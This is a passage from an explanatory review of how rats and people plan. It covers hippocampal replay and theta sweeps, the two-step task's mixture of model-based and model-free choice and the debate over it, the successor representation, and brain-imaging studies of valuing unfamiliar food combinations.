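|---|---|---|---|
| The right arm is worth 5, so it should turn right | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| The left arm is worth 4, so it should still turn left | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The left arm is worth 0, so it should turn right | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| At the distant fork, the other arm is better by 10 | 10 | 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.06 | 0.6 |

The second memory contains good news but has no priority, because the rat would turn left anyway. The third is worth replaying despite its bad news, because it saves the rat a wasted trip.

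The rule also explains why replay runs in two directions. When a rat finds unexpected food, the last step before the food becomes more valuable, so it is useful to update the step before that, and so on backward along the path. Before a run, the rat has usually learned less that is new, so need matters more. Need is highest for the places just ahead, so replay runs forward. Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki had found this pattern in 2007 in rats on a straight track. Of 887 forward replays, 841 occurred at the start of the track before a run, and of 464 reverse replays, 395 occurred at the end of the track after a run.

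The rule can even explain why a rat replays a path to a place it will avoid. In a 2017 experiment, rats that had been shocked at one end of a track later replayed the path to that end, then stayed away from it. Updating that path has a high gain if it stops the rat from walking into the shock.

However, an agent can't calculate the gain from a replay without knowing what the replay will change, and it finds that out only by doing the replay. The rule therefore describes which memories are worth replaying, but not how a brain could find them. Diekmann, Cheng and Piray (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, propose a simpler scheme, which favours experiences that are strong and similar to the one just replayed, and suppresses those that were replayed recently. This scheme also speeds up spatial learning, so replay that looks useful doesn't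 prove that the brain estimates how useful each replay will be.

### Sweeps into places no rat can go

The sweeps at the fork may have a much simpler explanation than deliberation. Much of the hippocampus's input comes from the entorhinal cortex, which contains grid cells. Each grid cell fires at many places that form a hexagonal grid. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) recorded from this area in 16 rats while the rats looked for scattered food in an open arena. They recorded between 384 and 1,522 cells in each session.

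The sweeps occurred even though the arena had no fork. In one theta cycle, the decoded position moved outward from the rat by an average of 22.5 cm, at about 24 degrees to one side of its head direction. In the next cycle, it usually moved to the other side. Of all runs of three sweeps, 80% alternated perfectly, compared with 61% when Vollan and colleagues shuffled the directions. Place cells in the hippocampus showed similar sweeps about 19 milliseconds later, and these pointed to the same side as the entorhinal sweeps about 70% of the time.

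The sweeps also alternated in darkness and during REM sleep. On a raised track they extended past the edge, and in the arena they passed through the walls, to places where the rats had never been. A rat has no reason to consider a route through a wall. Vollan and colleagues suggest that the sweeps survey nearby space as efficiently as possible. They simulated an agent that always aimed its next sweep where it would overlap least with earlier ones, and its sweeps also came to alternate between left and right. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* (2025) offers a possible mechanism, in which neurons that have just fired become less responsive, so the next sweep goes to the other side.

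*Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* (2026) shows how a survey of this kind could look like planning. It simulates straight entorhinal sweeps that don't depend on the shape of a T-maze, and place cells with fields on or near the maze. Decoding these place cells makes the sweeps appear to run down the left arm and then the right. So this alternation could occur without the rat considering either arm.

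A fixed left–right rhythm doesn't explain why Johnson's sweeps depended on the task and on experience. *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* (2021) reports that sequences reached further ahead as rats learned where the reward was, although this happened on error trials as well as correct ones. *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2025) suggests that sweeps may help encode the goal, since their length varies with its location. The direction of a sweep may therefore be automatic while its length reflects something the rat wants.

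### Replaying the arm that used to have food

Replay during ripples often has little to do with what the rat does next. *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan* (Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues, 2021) used a task designed to make planning easy to see. Four rats chose among eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward. Once a rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards there, the reward moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to search for it again. Before each choice, the rat had to wait 2 to 20 seconds with its nose in a port, which gave it plenty of time for replay.

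The rats most consistently replayed the previous goal, which no longer had any food. If they were planning, they should have replayed the arm they were about to enter, or at least the arms they were considering. While they searched for the new goal, the old one made up about 20% of the replays of distant places before a choice, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance. In a statistical model that separated the influences on replay, being the previous goal roughly doubled an arm's replay rate. The arm the rat was about to choose had only a small and inconsistent increase in its rate, and on average the rats replayed it less than once per trial.

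Replay didn't predict mistakes either. When rats knew where the food was but went to the wrong arm, they had replayed the correct arm at least as often as on correct trials. Gillespie and colleagues also tested whether replaying the old goal reminded rats to avoid it, and found that it made them neither more nor less likely to go there. Analyzing only the last replay before each choice gave similar results. The researchers conclude that replay helps preserve memories, especially of places that have often brought reward and places the rat hasn't visited lately.

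Their results also suggest another explanation for Pfeiffer and Foster's. The rats in the eight-arm maze began to replay the current goal reliably only after it had rewarded them about five times. The home well in the open arena gave chocolate repeatedly, which might be why it appeared so often in replay. That wouldn't explain why the home well appeared less often when the rat was about to go elsewhere, so that difference is still some evidence for planning.

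The results also don't fit the gain-and-need rule very well. Learning that the old goal is empty has a high gain the first time, but the rats stopped favouring that arm within a few trials, so replaying it after that should have changed nothing. Yet replay of the old goal peaked several trials after the food had gone and continued while the rats found and used at least two new goals. The results could still fit the rule if the rats expected the food to return there one day, but that would need separate evidence.

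Unlike these rats, which were experts and may no longer have needed to deliberate, rats that are learning to avoid a shock have good reason to think ahead. Yet *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (2023) found very few replays at the choice points in such a task. Most occurred where the rats waited for ten seconds between trials. There were a few suggestive exceptions. One rat twice replayed the shock arm and then took the safe one. Another twice replayed the shock arm followed by the safe arm, but on trials where it had no choice.

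More recent work doesn't rule out either view. The review *The hippocampus as a generative model* (2026) favours the idea that replay trains an internal model for future use rather than dictating the next choice. But *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026) reports that sequences in the three seconds before an animal sets off differ depending on where it is about to go.

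### Interfering with the sequences

Recordings alone can't show whether a rat uses these sequences to choose. Pfeiffer and Foster cite a 2012 experiment that used electrical pulses to disrupt sharp-wave ripples whenever they occurred in waking rats. In a W-shaped maze, the rats got worse at going from the middle arm to whichever outer arm they had not just visited. They could still return to the middle arm, which required only a fixed rule. In 2019, Antonio Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues improved rats' memory in a maze by making ripples last longer.

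Ripples therefore matter for some choices, but the pulses interrupted every ripple, whatever path it represented. A rat that can't recall which arm it just left will choose badly whether or not it imagines the arm ahead, so a failure of memory would explain the result as well as a failure of planning would.

Rats may also be able to plan some routes without the hippocampus. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals without a working hippocampus can still take new paths to a goal that stays in the same place. In Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, by contrast, the home well moved every day. The hippocampus may matter more for learning a new goal quickly than for working out how to reach a familiar one.

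### Evaluating, sampling or maintaining the map

Sampling is the best-supported explanation for the sweeps that follow the theta rhythm, because they cover the space around the rat whether or not it has a decision to make. Sampling can still contribute to evaluation. A program that averages rollouts also generates many futures without regard to how good they are, then scores them. The ventral striatum could similarly score whatever places the hippocampus represents. On this account, sweeps through walls would be useless, but they would do no harm if nothing scored them.

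Replay during ripples seems to help maintain the map more than it helps decide the next choice, at least in well-trained rats. Keeping a rarely visited arm in memory could still improve the rat's later predictions, and replay that updates stored values would affect choices long afterward. So the lack of a link between replay and the next choice is evidence against deliberation in the moment, but much weaker evidence against planning in advance.

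More selective interference could distinguish these possibilities. An experimenter would decode each sequence as it began and interrupt only those that ran down the left arm. If the rat was using the sequences to evaluate its options, its next choice should change, and the change should depend on what the left arm had to offer. If the sequences only maintained the map, the next choice should stay the same, but the rat's memory of the left arm should gradually worsen.

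## People choosing in a two-step gambling task

A revaluation test on a rat must be brief, because the animal starts to relearn as soon as it presses the lever and gets nothing. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) avoids this problem with a gambling task for people in which the worth of the options changes slightly on every trial. Each choice works as a small revaluation test, and a few hundred choices can show how much a person relies on prediction and how much on stored values.

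### Two symbols, two screens and a coin

On each trial, a person chooses between two symbols, here called A and B. Symbol A leads to a pink screen on 70% of trials and a blue screen on 30%. Symbol B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, and each of these has its own chance of paying a coin worth 20 pence. These chances drift separately and at random between 25% and 75%, so the person has to keep learning. The 70% and 30% chances never change. Participants knew this, and knew that each first symbol usually led to one particular screen, but had to find out which.

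The agent therefore only has to predict which screen is likely to follow. The outcome is scored in money, and hunger and thirst play no part.

The informative trials are those on which someone wins a coin after an unusual transition. Suppose the pink screen is worth 0.6 and the blue one 0.4, meaning that the better symbol on each screen pays a coin with that probability. The first choices are then worth

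A: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54
B: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46

The person chooses A, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. With a step size of 0.5, the win raises the value of the blue screen from 0.4 to 0.7. An agent that predicts now gets

A: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.63
B: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.67

and switches to B, the symbol that usually leads to the blue screen. It switches even though it has just won by choosing A. A model-free agent that stores a value for each first symbol raises A from 0.54 to 0.77, leaves B at 0.46, and chooses A again. The table shows which way each agent leans after the four possible kinds of trial.

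| Last trial | Agent that repeats rewarded choices | Agent that predicts the next screen |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, coin | Stay | Stay |
| Usual screen, no coin | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual screen, coin | Stay | Switch |
| Unusual screen, no coin | Switch | Stay |

### A mixture of both

Daw and colleagues gave the task to 17 people, who each made about 200 first choices while lying in a brain scanner. Receiving a coin made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as it would for a model-free agent. But the coin's effect also depended on whether the screen had been the usual one, as it would only for the predicting agent. Both effects were clear in the group, but the first appeared in only 14 people, the second in 10, and both in 7.

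To measure the mixture, the researchers fitted a program that works out both values for each first symbol and combines them:

combined value = w × predicted value + (1 − w) × stored value

The median weight on prediction, w, was 0.39. In the example above, that weight gives combined values of 0.72 for A and 0.54 for B. Prediction narrows A's lead from 0.31 to 0.17, so a person with this weight would usually stay with A but would switch more often than a purely model-free agent. This difference shows up only over many trials.

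The scanner results were more surprising, because activity in the ventral striatum tends to follow prediction errors, and most researchers had assumed that these errors came from a purely model-free system. The two methods give different errors when the person in the example chooses A again and reaches the pink screen, worth 0.6. The stored value of 0.77 gives an error of −0.17, while the predicted value of 0.63 gives an error of only −0.03. Activity in the ventral striatum fitted a blend of the two kinds of error better than the model-free errors alone, and the prediction-based errors contributed more to the signal in people whose choices relied more on prediction.

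An agent that plans does not need prediction errors of this kind, because it learns which screen follows which symbol and how often each pays. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain may use the model's predictions to train its stored values. They also warn that the two parts of the signal may have different sources, because a scanner measures blood oxygen, which reflects several kinds of neural activity.

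### Seeing the next stage in the brain

Choices that take account of the usual transitions don't show when the person did the predicting. The slides for Daw's *computational mechanisms of decision making* present an experiment, published in 2015, in which Bradley Doll and colleagues investigated this timing. Their 20 participants started each trial with a choice between two faces or between two tools. One face and one tool always led to pictures of scenes, and the other face and tool always led to pictures of body parts. Someone who won a coin after choosing a face could use that win when next choosing between the tools, but only if they knew which tool led to the same kind of picture as that face.

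A win did affect people's choices when the next trial began with the other kind of picture, but it had a larger effect when the next trial began with the same kind. This too looks like a mixture, although a person could get the same result by crediting both the face and the tool as soon as the coin arrived. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (2023) makes the same point about a similar task.

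Scenes and body parts activate different visual regions of the brain, so the researchers could look for activity related to the next stage as people chose. They used trials where two grey boxes replaced the second stage, so that nothing on the screen could produce this activity. In people whose choices relied more on prediction, the region for the kind of picture they were about to reach was more active relative to the region for the other kind. People whose choices were more model-free had stronger model-free prediction errors in the putamen, another part of the striatum.

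This is better evidence of looking ahead than choices alone can give, but the link between brain activity and choices was only just statistically significant (p = 0.036). The activity also favoured the option that the person chose, so it could reflect a decision already made. The same problem affects the replays recorded in rats.

### Which method to trust

Daw, Niv and Dayan propose in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) that if the brain has both a predicted and a stored value for the same action, it uses whichever is less uncertain.

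Stored values take more experience to become reliable, but looking one up avoids the errors that accumulate with each step of a search through a model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after n rewards a predicted value has an uncertainty of 1/n plus 0.01 for each step searched, while a stored value has an uncertainty of 2/n plus 0.015. The 0.015 is included because the world may have changed since the agent stored the value. A rat presses a lever and then goes to the food tray, so evaluating the press takes two steps of search and evaluating the visit to the tray takes one.

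| Action | Rewards so far | Uncertainty of prediction | Uncertainty of stored value | More trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the lever | 100 | 0.030 | 0.035 | Prediction |
| Pressing the lever | 400 | 0.0225 | 0.020 | Stored value |
| Going to the tray | 400 | 0.0125 | 0.020 | Prediction |

The full theory behaves the same way. It accounts for rats that keep pressing for a spoiled food after long training, and for the weaker evidence that their visits to the tray stay sensitive to the food's worth. It also explains why rats trained with two actions and two foods stay sensitive to the food's worth: their experience is spread more thinly, so their stored values remain uncertain for longer. The effects of brain damage fit the idea of two separate systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum still respond to the food's worth after long training, while rats with damage to part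 of the prefrontal cortex ignore it even after moderate training.

*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) proposes that the brain tracks how much reward each method earns in a given task, subtracts a penalty for the mental effort of planning, and uses the method that has the higher result. People do seem to treat mental effort as a drawback, since they avoid demanding tasks unless someone pays them enough.

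Planning in the two-step task depends on limited mental resources. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's choices showed almost no sign of prediction on trials where they also had to remember two numbers. In another experiment, magnetic pulses that disrupted part of the right prefrontal cortex made people rely more on stored values. These findings fit both theories, because distraction makes planning both harder and more prone to error. Raising the stakes would separate the theories better. If a coin is worth five times as much, planning can earn more, but its predictions are no more certain.

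The original task is a poor test of the cost-benefit theory because planning barely increases earnings. When the screens are worth 0.6 and 0.4, choosing the better first symbol raises the chance of a coin by only 0.08, which is worth 1.6 pence. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool and colleagues, 2016) examines this problem. It reports that simulated agents that planned more earned no more money, and neither did people who planned more. The theory therefore needs an explanation for why people plan in this task at all. Perhaps they have learned from everyday life that planning helps, and 200 trials are too few to unlearn it.

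In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage task to test whether people can learn where planning is worthwhile. They conclude that the demands of the environment guide which method people use.

### Training stored values between choices

The two methods may also cooperate. In Dyna, the program described earlier that plans in advance, the internal model supplies imagined experience and the stored values learn from it. Gershman, Markman and Otto, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (2014), looked for the same arrangement in people, using an experiment in four phases:

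1. People learned which of two screens each of two pictures led to, without any rewards.
2. They chose between the two pictures for money and went no further. One picture paid 2 cents and the other 1 cent, so they came to prefer the first.
3. They started directly on the later screens and found that the screen behind the 1-cent picture paid far more than the other.
4. They chose between the two original pictures again, without seeing what they earned.

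The experiment measured how much more often people chose the 1-cent picture in phase four than in phase two. A simple model-free agent should not change its choices, because it has never gone from that picture to the large rewards in one unbroken sequence. A simple model-based agent should not change either, because phase four ends after the first choice, so the large rewards are out of reach and the 2-cent picture is still better. A Dyna agent should choose the 1-cent picture more often. During phase three, it simulates choosing that picture, predicts that the rich screen will follow, and raises the picture's stored value. It then uses that value in phase four, although the value no longer suits the task.

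People did shift towards the 1-cent picture, but they shifted less if they had to do a demanding second task during phase three. Dyna predicts this if the second task interferes with the imagining. It also predicts that distracted people will catch up if they get more time, so in further experiments Gershman and colleagues lengthened phase three or added a rest after it. Simulations of Dyna reproduced the general pattern of results.

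A simpler explanation for the shift is that some people were confused. The instructions had told them to consider the later screens when choosing between the first two pictures, so some may have kept doing so in phase four and worked out the change on the spot. The last experiment addressed this by moving the second task to phase four, where it should interfere with planning at the moment of choice but not with planning already finished. Gershman and colleagues conclude from all four experiments that cooperation fits people's behavior better than simple competition, but accept that other versions of the competing methods could probably explain the results too.

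### A stored forecast of what follows

An agent can also store something halfway between a full model and a single value. The *successor representation* is a stored forecast of which states will follow the present one. For each state s, the agent keeps a number M(s, s′) for every other state s′, which says how often it expects to visit s′, with later visits discounted. This is the same quantity as "need" in the gain-and-need rule for replay. To get the value of s, the agent multiplies each of these numbers by the reward in that state and adds up:

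V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) explains why this method is attractive. An agent can use ordinary model-free updates to learn values from a forecast of where each state tends to lead, yet its choices can look as if it were planning. It doesn't have to imagine the future one step at a time, because it has already added up the states likely to follow.

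The weakness is that the sums go out of date when the order of events changes. Suppose one sequence of pictures runs 1, 3, 5 and ends with 10 coins, while another runs 2, 4, 6 and ends with 1 coin. Picture 5 comes two steps after picture 1, so with γ at 0.9 it has a weight of 0.81 in the forecast for picture 1. Picture 1 is therefore worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and picture 2 is worth 0.81 × 1 = 0.81.

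The experimenter then makes one of two changes and lets the person see only the later part of each sequence. In one version, the rewards of pictures 5 and 6 are swapped. The stored forecast still holds, and with the new rewards it gives 0.81 for picture 1 and 8.1 for picture 2, so the agent correctly switches to picture 2. In the other version, the rewards stay the same, but picture 3 now leads to picture 6 and picture 4 to picture 5. Picture 2 is again the better start, but the agent has not seen picture 1 or 2 since the change, so its forecast still connects picture 1 with picture 5 and it keeps choosing picture 1.

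| Agent | Rewards change places | Order of pictures changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values only | Stays with picture 1 | Stays with picture 1 |
| Successor representation | Switches | Stays with picture 1 |
| Full prediction | Switches | Switches |

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a test of this form and notes that researchers have traditionally treated success in either version as a sign of model-based learning. Momennejad, Russek, Cheong and colleagues, in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), compared the two versions to look for stored forecasts in people. People had more difficulty when the order changed than when the rewards did, as *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* also reports. We would expect this if they relied at least partly on stored forecasts. But a full predictor could make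 the same mistakes if it had not properly learned the new order, so the argument depends on people having learned both kinds of change equally well.

The transitions in the two-step task never change, so an agent could store "A leads to pink 0.7, blue 0.3" and multiply those numbers by the latest value of each screen. It would then switch to B after A led to a win on the less likely blue screen, just as a planner would. The task can therefore show that people use knowledge of which screen is likely to follow each choice, but not that they work out the forecast again each time. The program that stored how much salt to expect reproduced the behavior of the salt-hungry rats in a similar way.

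### Magic carpets and muddled models

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare began to doubt that people mix the two methods after getting results that neither method could explain. In their blog post, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they describe how some participants in their version of the task became less likely to repeat a choice after a reward. Feher da Silva and Hare decided that people had misunderstood the task and rewrote the instructions as a story with a reason for each event, including the unusual transitions. In one version the player travelled by magic carpet, and in another by spaceship.

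The probabilities were the same as in the original task, but people's choices were not. A 2018 poster by Feher da Silva and Hare gives the median weight on prediction in four groups:

| Version of the task | People | Median weight on prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 | 0.39 |
| Later repeat with abstract symbols | 206 | 0.27 |
| Magic carpet | 21 | 0.76 |
| Spaceship | 24 | 0.79 |

In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare argue that people given good instructions show little or no model-free influence. They think the apparent mixture of model-based and model-free choice can come from people who always predict outcomes but have a wrong model of the task.

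One of their simulated agents shows how. It always plans, but it learns quickly from usual screens, with a step size of 0.8, and slowly from unusual ones, with a step size of 0.2, as a person might who dismissed an unusual screen as a fluke. Let this agent choose A in the earlier example, land on the blue screen and win. The value of the blue screen rises only from 0.4 to 0.52, so that

A: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.52 = 0.576
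B: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.544

and the agent stays with A. It has predicted both outcomes and repeated a rewarded choice all the same. The standard analysis counts this as model-free influence and classes the agent as a mixture. Another simulated planner, which wrongly believed that one of the first symbols brought bad luck on the next screen, also looked like a mixture.

Researchers can also mistake a habit for planning. A person could learn a rule such as "after a coin on the blue screen, choose B" and follow it without predicting anything. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015) examines this problem. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), Feher da Silva and Hare show that small changes to the task can make even an ordinary model-free agent produce the pattern that researchers usually take as evidence of a model.

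### Replies to the criticism

Better instructions don't always remove the mixture. When researchers in Madrid repeated the magic-carpet experiment with 59 students, they found a mixture again, with less reliance on prediction than in the original. Leaving out the students who had failed questions about the rules made no meaningful difference. In a second group of 59, the symbols stayed in fixed places on the screen, and a reward made people repeat their choice slightly more often than it did in the first group. Part of the model-free influence may therefore come from linking a picture with a particular hand movement, which is difficult in the usual version of the task because the symbols swap sides.

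People can also know the structure of the task without using it to choose. Daw's slides describe a developmental study in which younger participants could say which planet a rocket usually visited, and reacted differently when it went to an unusual one, but their choices showed little planning. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* (2020) similarly reports that people's mouse movements showed knowledge that their choices didn't reflect. A wrong model of the task therefore can't fully explain why these people didn't plan more. Castro Rodrigues (2022) describes the effect of clearer instructions more modestly, as an increase in the influence of prediction relative to stored values.

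The brain evidence is also disputed. A later analysis argues that flaws in the earlier methods probably produced the blended signal in the ventral striatum, and it finds no sign of model-free prediction errors there after correcting those flaws. It also reports that instructions which made people plan more correctly reduced their mental effort. This is a problem for the cost-benefit theory, which assumes that planning takes more effort. Kool and colleagues could answer that clear instructions make planning easier, so people should do more of it, but then stored values lose much of their advantage in a task this small.

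The question matters because psychiatrists have used the task to study compulsive behaviour. Daw's slides present an online study of 1,413 people in which those with more compulsive symptoms, across several diagnoses, scored lower on the use of prediction. Anxiety and depression showed no such link. The low scores could mean that compulsive people act more from habit, but these participants may instead have been planning with wrong beliefs about how the game works. Feher da Silva and Hare conclude that a simple division into model-free and model-based learning can't explain the connection.

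Researchers have also changed how they analyse the choices. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) gives the predicted and stored values separate strengths, instead of one shared weight, and allows for a tendency to repeat the last choice. *The choice-wide behavioral association study* (2026) searches for informative sequences of choices and compares them with the standard analysis's predictions. Such a method could detect strategies that are neither simple repetition nor correct planning, including that of a planner who dismisses every unusual screen as chance.

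## People judging foods they have never tasted

In the two-step task, people could try every symbol before they had to rely on it. Someone offered tea jelly for the first time knows what tea and jelly are like, but has no memory of eating them together. In 2013 the neuroscientists Helen Barron, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens used brain scans to study how people value such foods.

### Tea jelly, beetroot custard and onion mints

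Barron and colleagues made 13 new foods by pairing familiar ones. Besides tea jelly, the foods included beetroot custard, onion mints, pesto with Nutella, and a raspberry and avocado smoothie. The experimenters randomly assigned 39 volunteers to two groups. The first group, of 19, could look at the new foods but not taste or smell them. The other 20 volunteers tasted each food once. The experimenters excluded one of these 20 from the analysis for poor performance, which left 19 in each group.

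In the scanner, people made 78 choices between pairs of the new foods. They had agreed to eat the food they chose on one randomly picked trial, so they had a reason to choose carefully. Afterwards, an auction measured how much they would pay for each food. During the choices, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the middle of the forehead, followed the value of the food they picked. Activity there also follows the value of familiar foods, so this result doesn't show how people arrived at a value for a food they had never eaten.

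In a second task, the experimenters looked for the components of that value. They chose two of the new foods for each person, such as tea jelly and the avocado smoothie, and let the person taste all four ingredients. The person then learned which abstract shape stood for each food and ingredient. In the scanner, the person saw the shapes one after another and had to imagine each food as vividly as possible. The experimenters occasionally asked a question such as "Was the outcome salty?" to check that the person was doing this.

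### A weaker response after tea

Every point a scanner measures contains many neurons, so it can't pick out the ones that represent tea. Barron and colleagues therefore used *repetition suppression*, the tendency of neurons to respond less to something they have just responded to.

Suppose a brain area contains some neurons for tea and others for jelly, and each set normally gives a response of 10, but only 8 if it has just been active. If people imagine tea jelly by reusing both sets, the total response is 10 + 10 = 20 just after they imagine avocado, but 8 + 10 = 18 just after they imagine tea. If they instead used separate neurons for tea jelly, the response would be the same in both cases. A weaker response to tea jelly after tea therefore suggests that the brain is reusing its memory of tea.

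People who had not tasted the new foods showed this pattern in the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus. In the medial prefrontal cortex, tea also produced a weaker response after jelly than after avocado, as if imagining tea and jelly together had linked them. Both effects were weaker in people who had tasted the new foods. In those who had not, the effects faded after the first of three 20-minute sessions, although the link between the ingredients did not clearly fade in the hippocampus.

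The table gives the p-value for each comparison.

| Comparison | Medial prefrontal cortex | Hippocampus |
|---|---|---|
| New food: weaker response after its own ingredient | < 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Ingredient: weaker response after its partner | 0.014 | 0.367 |
| First effect smaller in people who had tasted the food | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| First effect smaller in later sessions | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Second effect smaller in later sessions | 0.041 | 0.785 |

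The evidence for reuse is fairly good, at least in the medial prefrontal cortex. The hippocampal result appeared only when the researchers restricted the analysis to that region. The evidence for fading is weaker. Broader analyses found significant differences between groups and between sessions, but the last three rows come from tests that looked for a change in only one direction. A two-sided test would double those p-values, turning 0.024 into 0.048 and 0.041 into 0.082.

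The people who had tasted tea jelly showed less suppression, even though they had learned the same shapes. So learning shapes for both tea and tea jelly, and then being reminded of one by the other, doesn't explain the suppression. Boredom doesn't explain the fading either, because people became faster and more accurate at the imagining task, and the medial prefrontal cortex still responded less when the same food came up twice in a row.

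Barron and colleagues suggest that one taste, or enough imagining, gives the brain a separate memory of tea jelly, so it no longer has to combine its memories of tea and jelly each time. Learning by imagining is similar to planning in advance with Dyna, except that here it seems to train a memory of the outcome instead of a stored value for an action.

### Adding up the parts

A person could value tea jelly without imagining its taste, by adding up or averaging what tea and jelly are worth separately. *Gaze differences in configural and elemental evaluation during multi-attribute decision-making* calls this "elemental" evaluation, as opposed to "configural" evaluation, in which the value is specific to the combination. Repetition suppression alone can't distinguish the two, because someone who adds up the parts also has to think of tea and jelly.

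The auction provides better evidence. People who put a higher value on their two new foods showed a stronger link between the ingredients, with a correlation of 0.47 in the medial prefrontal cortex and 0.58 in the hippocampus. The correlations changed little, to 0.51 and 0.60, when Barron and colleagues statistically removed the value of the ingredients themselves. If a new food's value were only the sum of its ingredients' values, this should have left little to correlate. But these figures come from 18 people, and those who liked the idea of tea jelly may have thought about it harder.

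A stricter test would use four ingredients in all four pairings. Suppose someone values strawberry with custard at 8, tomato with pesto at 8, strawberry with pesto at 2 and tomato with custard at 1. If people add up the parts, then

V(strawberry custard) + V(tomato pesto) = V(strawberry pesto) + V(tomato custard)

because each side contains every ingredient once. Here the left side is 16 and the right side is 3, so no set of values for the separate ingredients could produce these ratings. The 13 foods in the experiment don't include such a set of four. Even this test would show only that people take the combination into account. They might do so with a rule such as "sweet goes with sweet", without imagining any taste.

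Studies of patients with brain damage provide some evidence that the two kinds of evaluation are separate. *Under construction* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2020) reviews studies of patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which includes the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex. In one study, the patients chose between invented objects called fribbles. They chose correctly when they could add up the values of an object's features, but had trouble when the object's value depended on a combination of two features.

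The same kind of damage changes how people judge real things. When choosing between political candidates, patients gave less weight than usual to how competent a candidate looked, but about the usual weight to attractiveness. When judging paintings, they gave less weight to emotion but not to visual balance. Vaidya and Fellows suggest that competence and emotion may be harder to judge because the viewer has to put them together from simpler features, such as a figure's expression and what is happening in the scene.

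These studies show that the brain can do more than add up the values of a combination's parts, but the other method may not be simulation, since a person can also learn from experience what a combination is worth. A more direct test would be to ask these patients to judge combinations they have never tasted, like pesto with Nutella. If they can only add, they should overvalue pairs of delicious ingredients that clash.

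### Putting the parts in the right order

The brain seems to combine known parts even when there is nothing to value. Schwartenbeck, Baram and colleagues (2023), in *Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit*, taught 30 people to build silhouettes out of nine blocks. The blocks can be connected in at least six trillion ways, so nobody could have learned every silhouette separately. In the scanner, people saw new silhouettes and had to work out how to build them. When a silhouette shared blocks with the one before, activity was weaker in a part of the medial prefrontal cortex that overlapped with the area found in the tea jelly experiment. The suppression in that experiment may therefore reflect assembling the food, with scoring it as a further step.

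Schwartenbeck and colleagues point out that the tea jelly result does not cover how the parts are arranged, which can greatly affect value. For example, a bridge over a crocodile is better than a crocodile on a bridge, though the parts are the same.

To look for arrangement, they did arithmetic with patterns of brain activity. Write WX for block W on top of block X. If the brain represents "W on top" and "X below" as separate pieces that it can combine, then

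WX − YX + YZ = WZ

because "X below" and "Y on top" cancel out. In the medial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus, the pattern that this sum predicted was closer to the real pattern for WZ than to the pattern for ZW, which has the same blocks the other way up.

In a second experiment, 20 people solved similar puzzles while sensors measured their brains' magnetic fields, which change fast enough to reveal the order in which people represented the blocks. One block was part of every silhouette. At first, sequences of activity linked this block to all the others, including one missing from the silhouette. Later, they linked it only to blocks in the silhouette. Schwartenbeck and colleagues interpret the sequences as replay that tests possible arrangements. But the people were working out a shape in front of them, so the experiment doesn't show that the brain uses such sequences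 to imagine future outcomes.

*Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (Bakermans, Warren and colleagues, 2025) explains why building from known parts is useful. The researchers trained simulated agents to find a reward in rooms with walls. An agent that knew only its position in the room failed when the walls and the reward moved. An agent that represented its distance and direction from each wall and from the reward could find its way in a new room at once, because it had already learned what to do about walls and rewards.

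They propose that the hippocampus puts such maps together during replay. They tested this on recordings from animals searching for a home well, in a task like Pfeiffer and Foster's. After a replay that began at the home well, neurons tended to fire more at the places where they had fired in the replay. Replays that began elsewhere had no such effect, which supports the proposal.

*Reasoning with programs in replay* extends the idea from maps to reasoning in general. Food may be a harder case than space, though, because one ingredient may change how another tastes, as pesto may with Nutella. The model of Bakermans and colleagues can update each part of a space separately, since a step east changes the direction of a wall in the same way whatever else is in the room.

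### Imagining a need

People can imagine both new foods and new bodily states. In *Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Lin, Horner and colleagues (2015) asked 19 people in a scanner to imagine being thirsty, hungry, cold or tired in a particular place. The participants then saw pictures of two things and imagined seeing them there without using them. For example, someone might imagine being thirsty in a forest and coming across a chicken burger. They rated how much they had wanted each thing in the imagined situation, and after the scan they rated how much they liked it in daily life.

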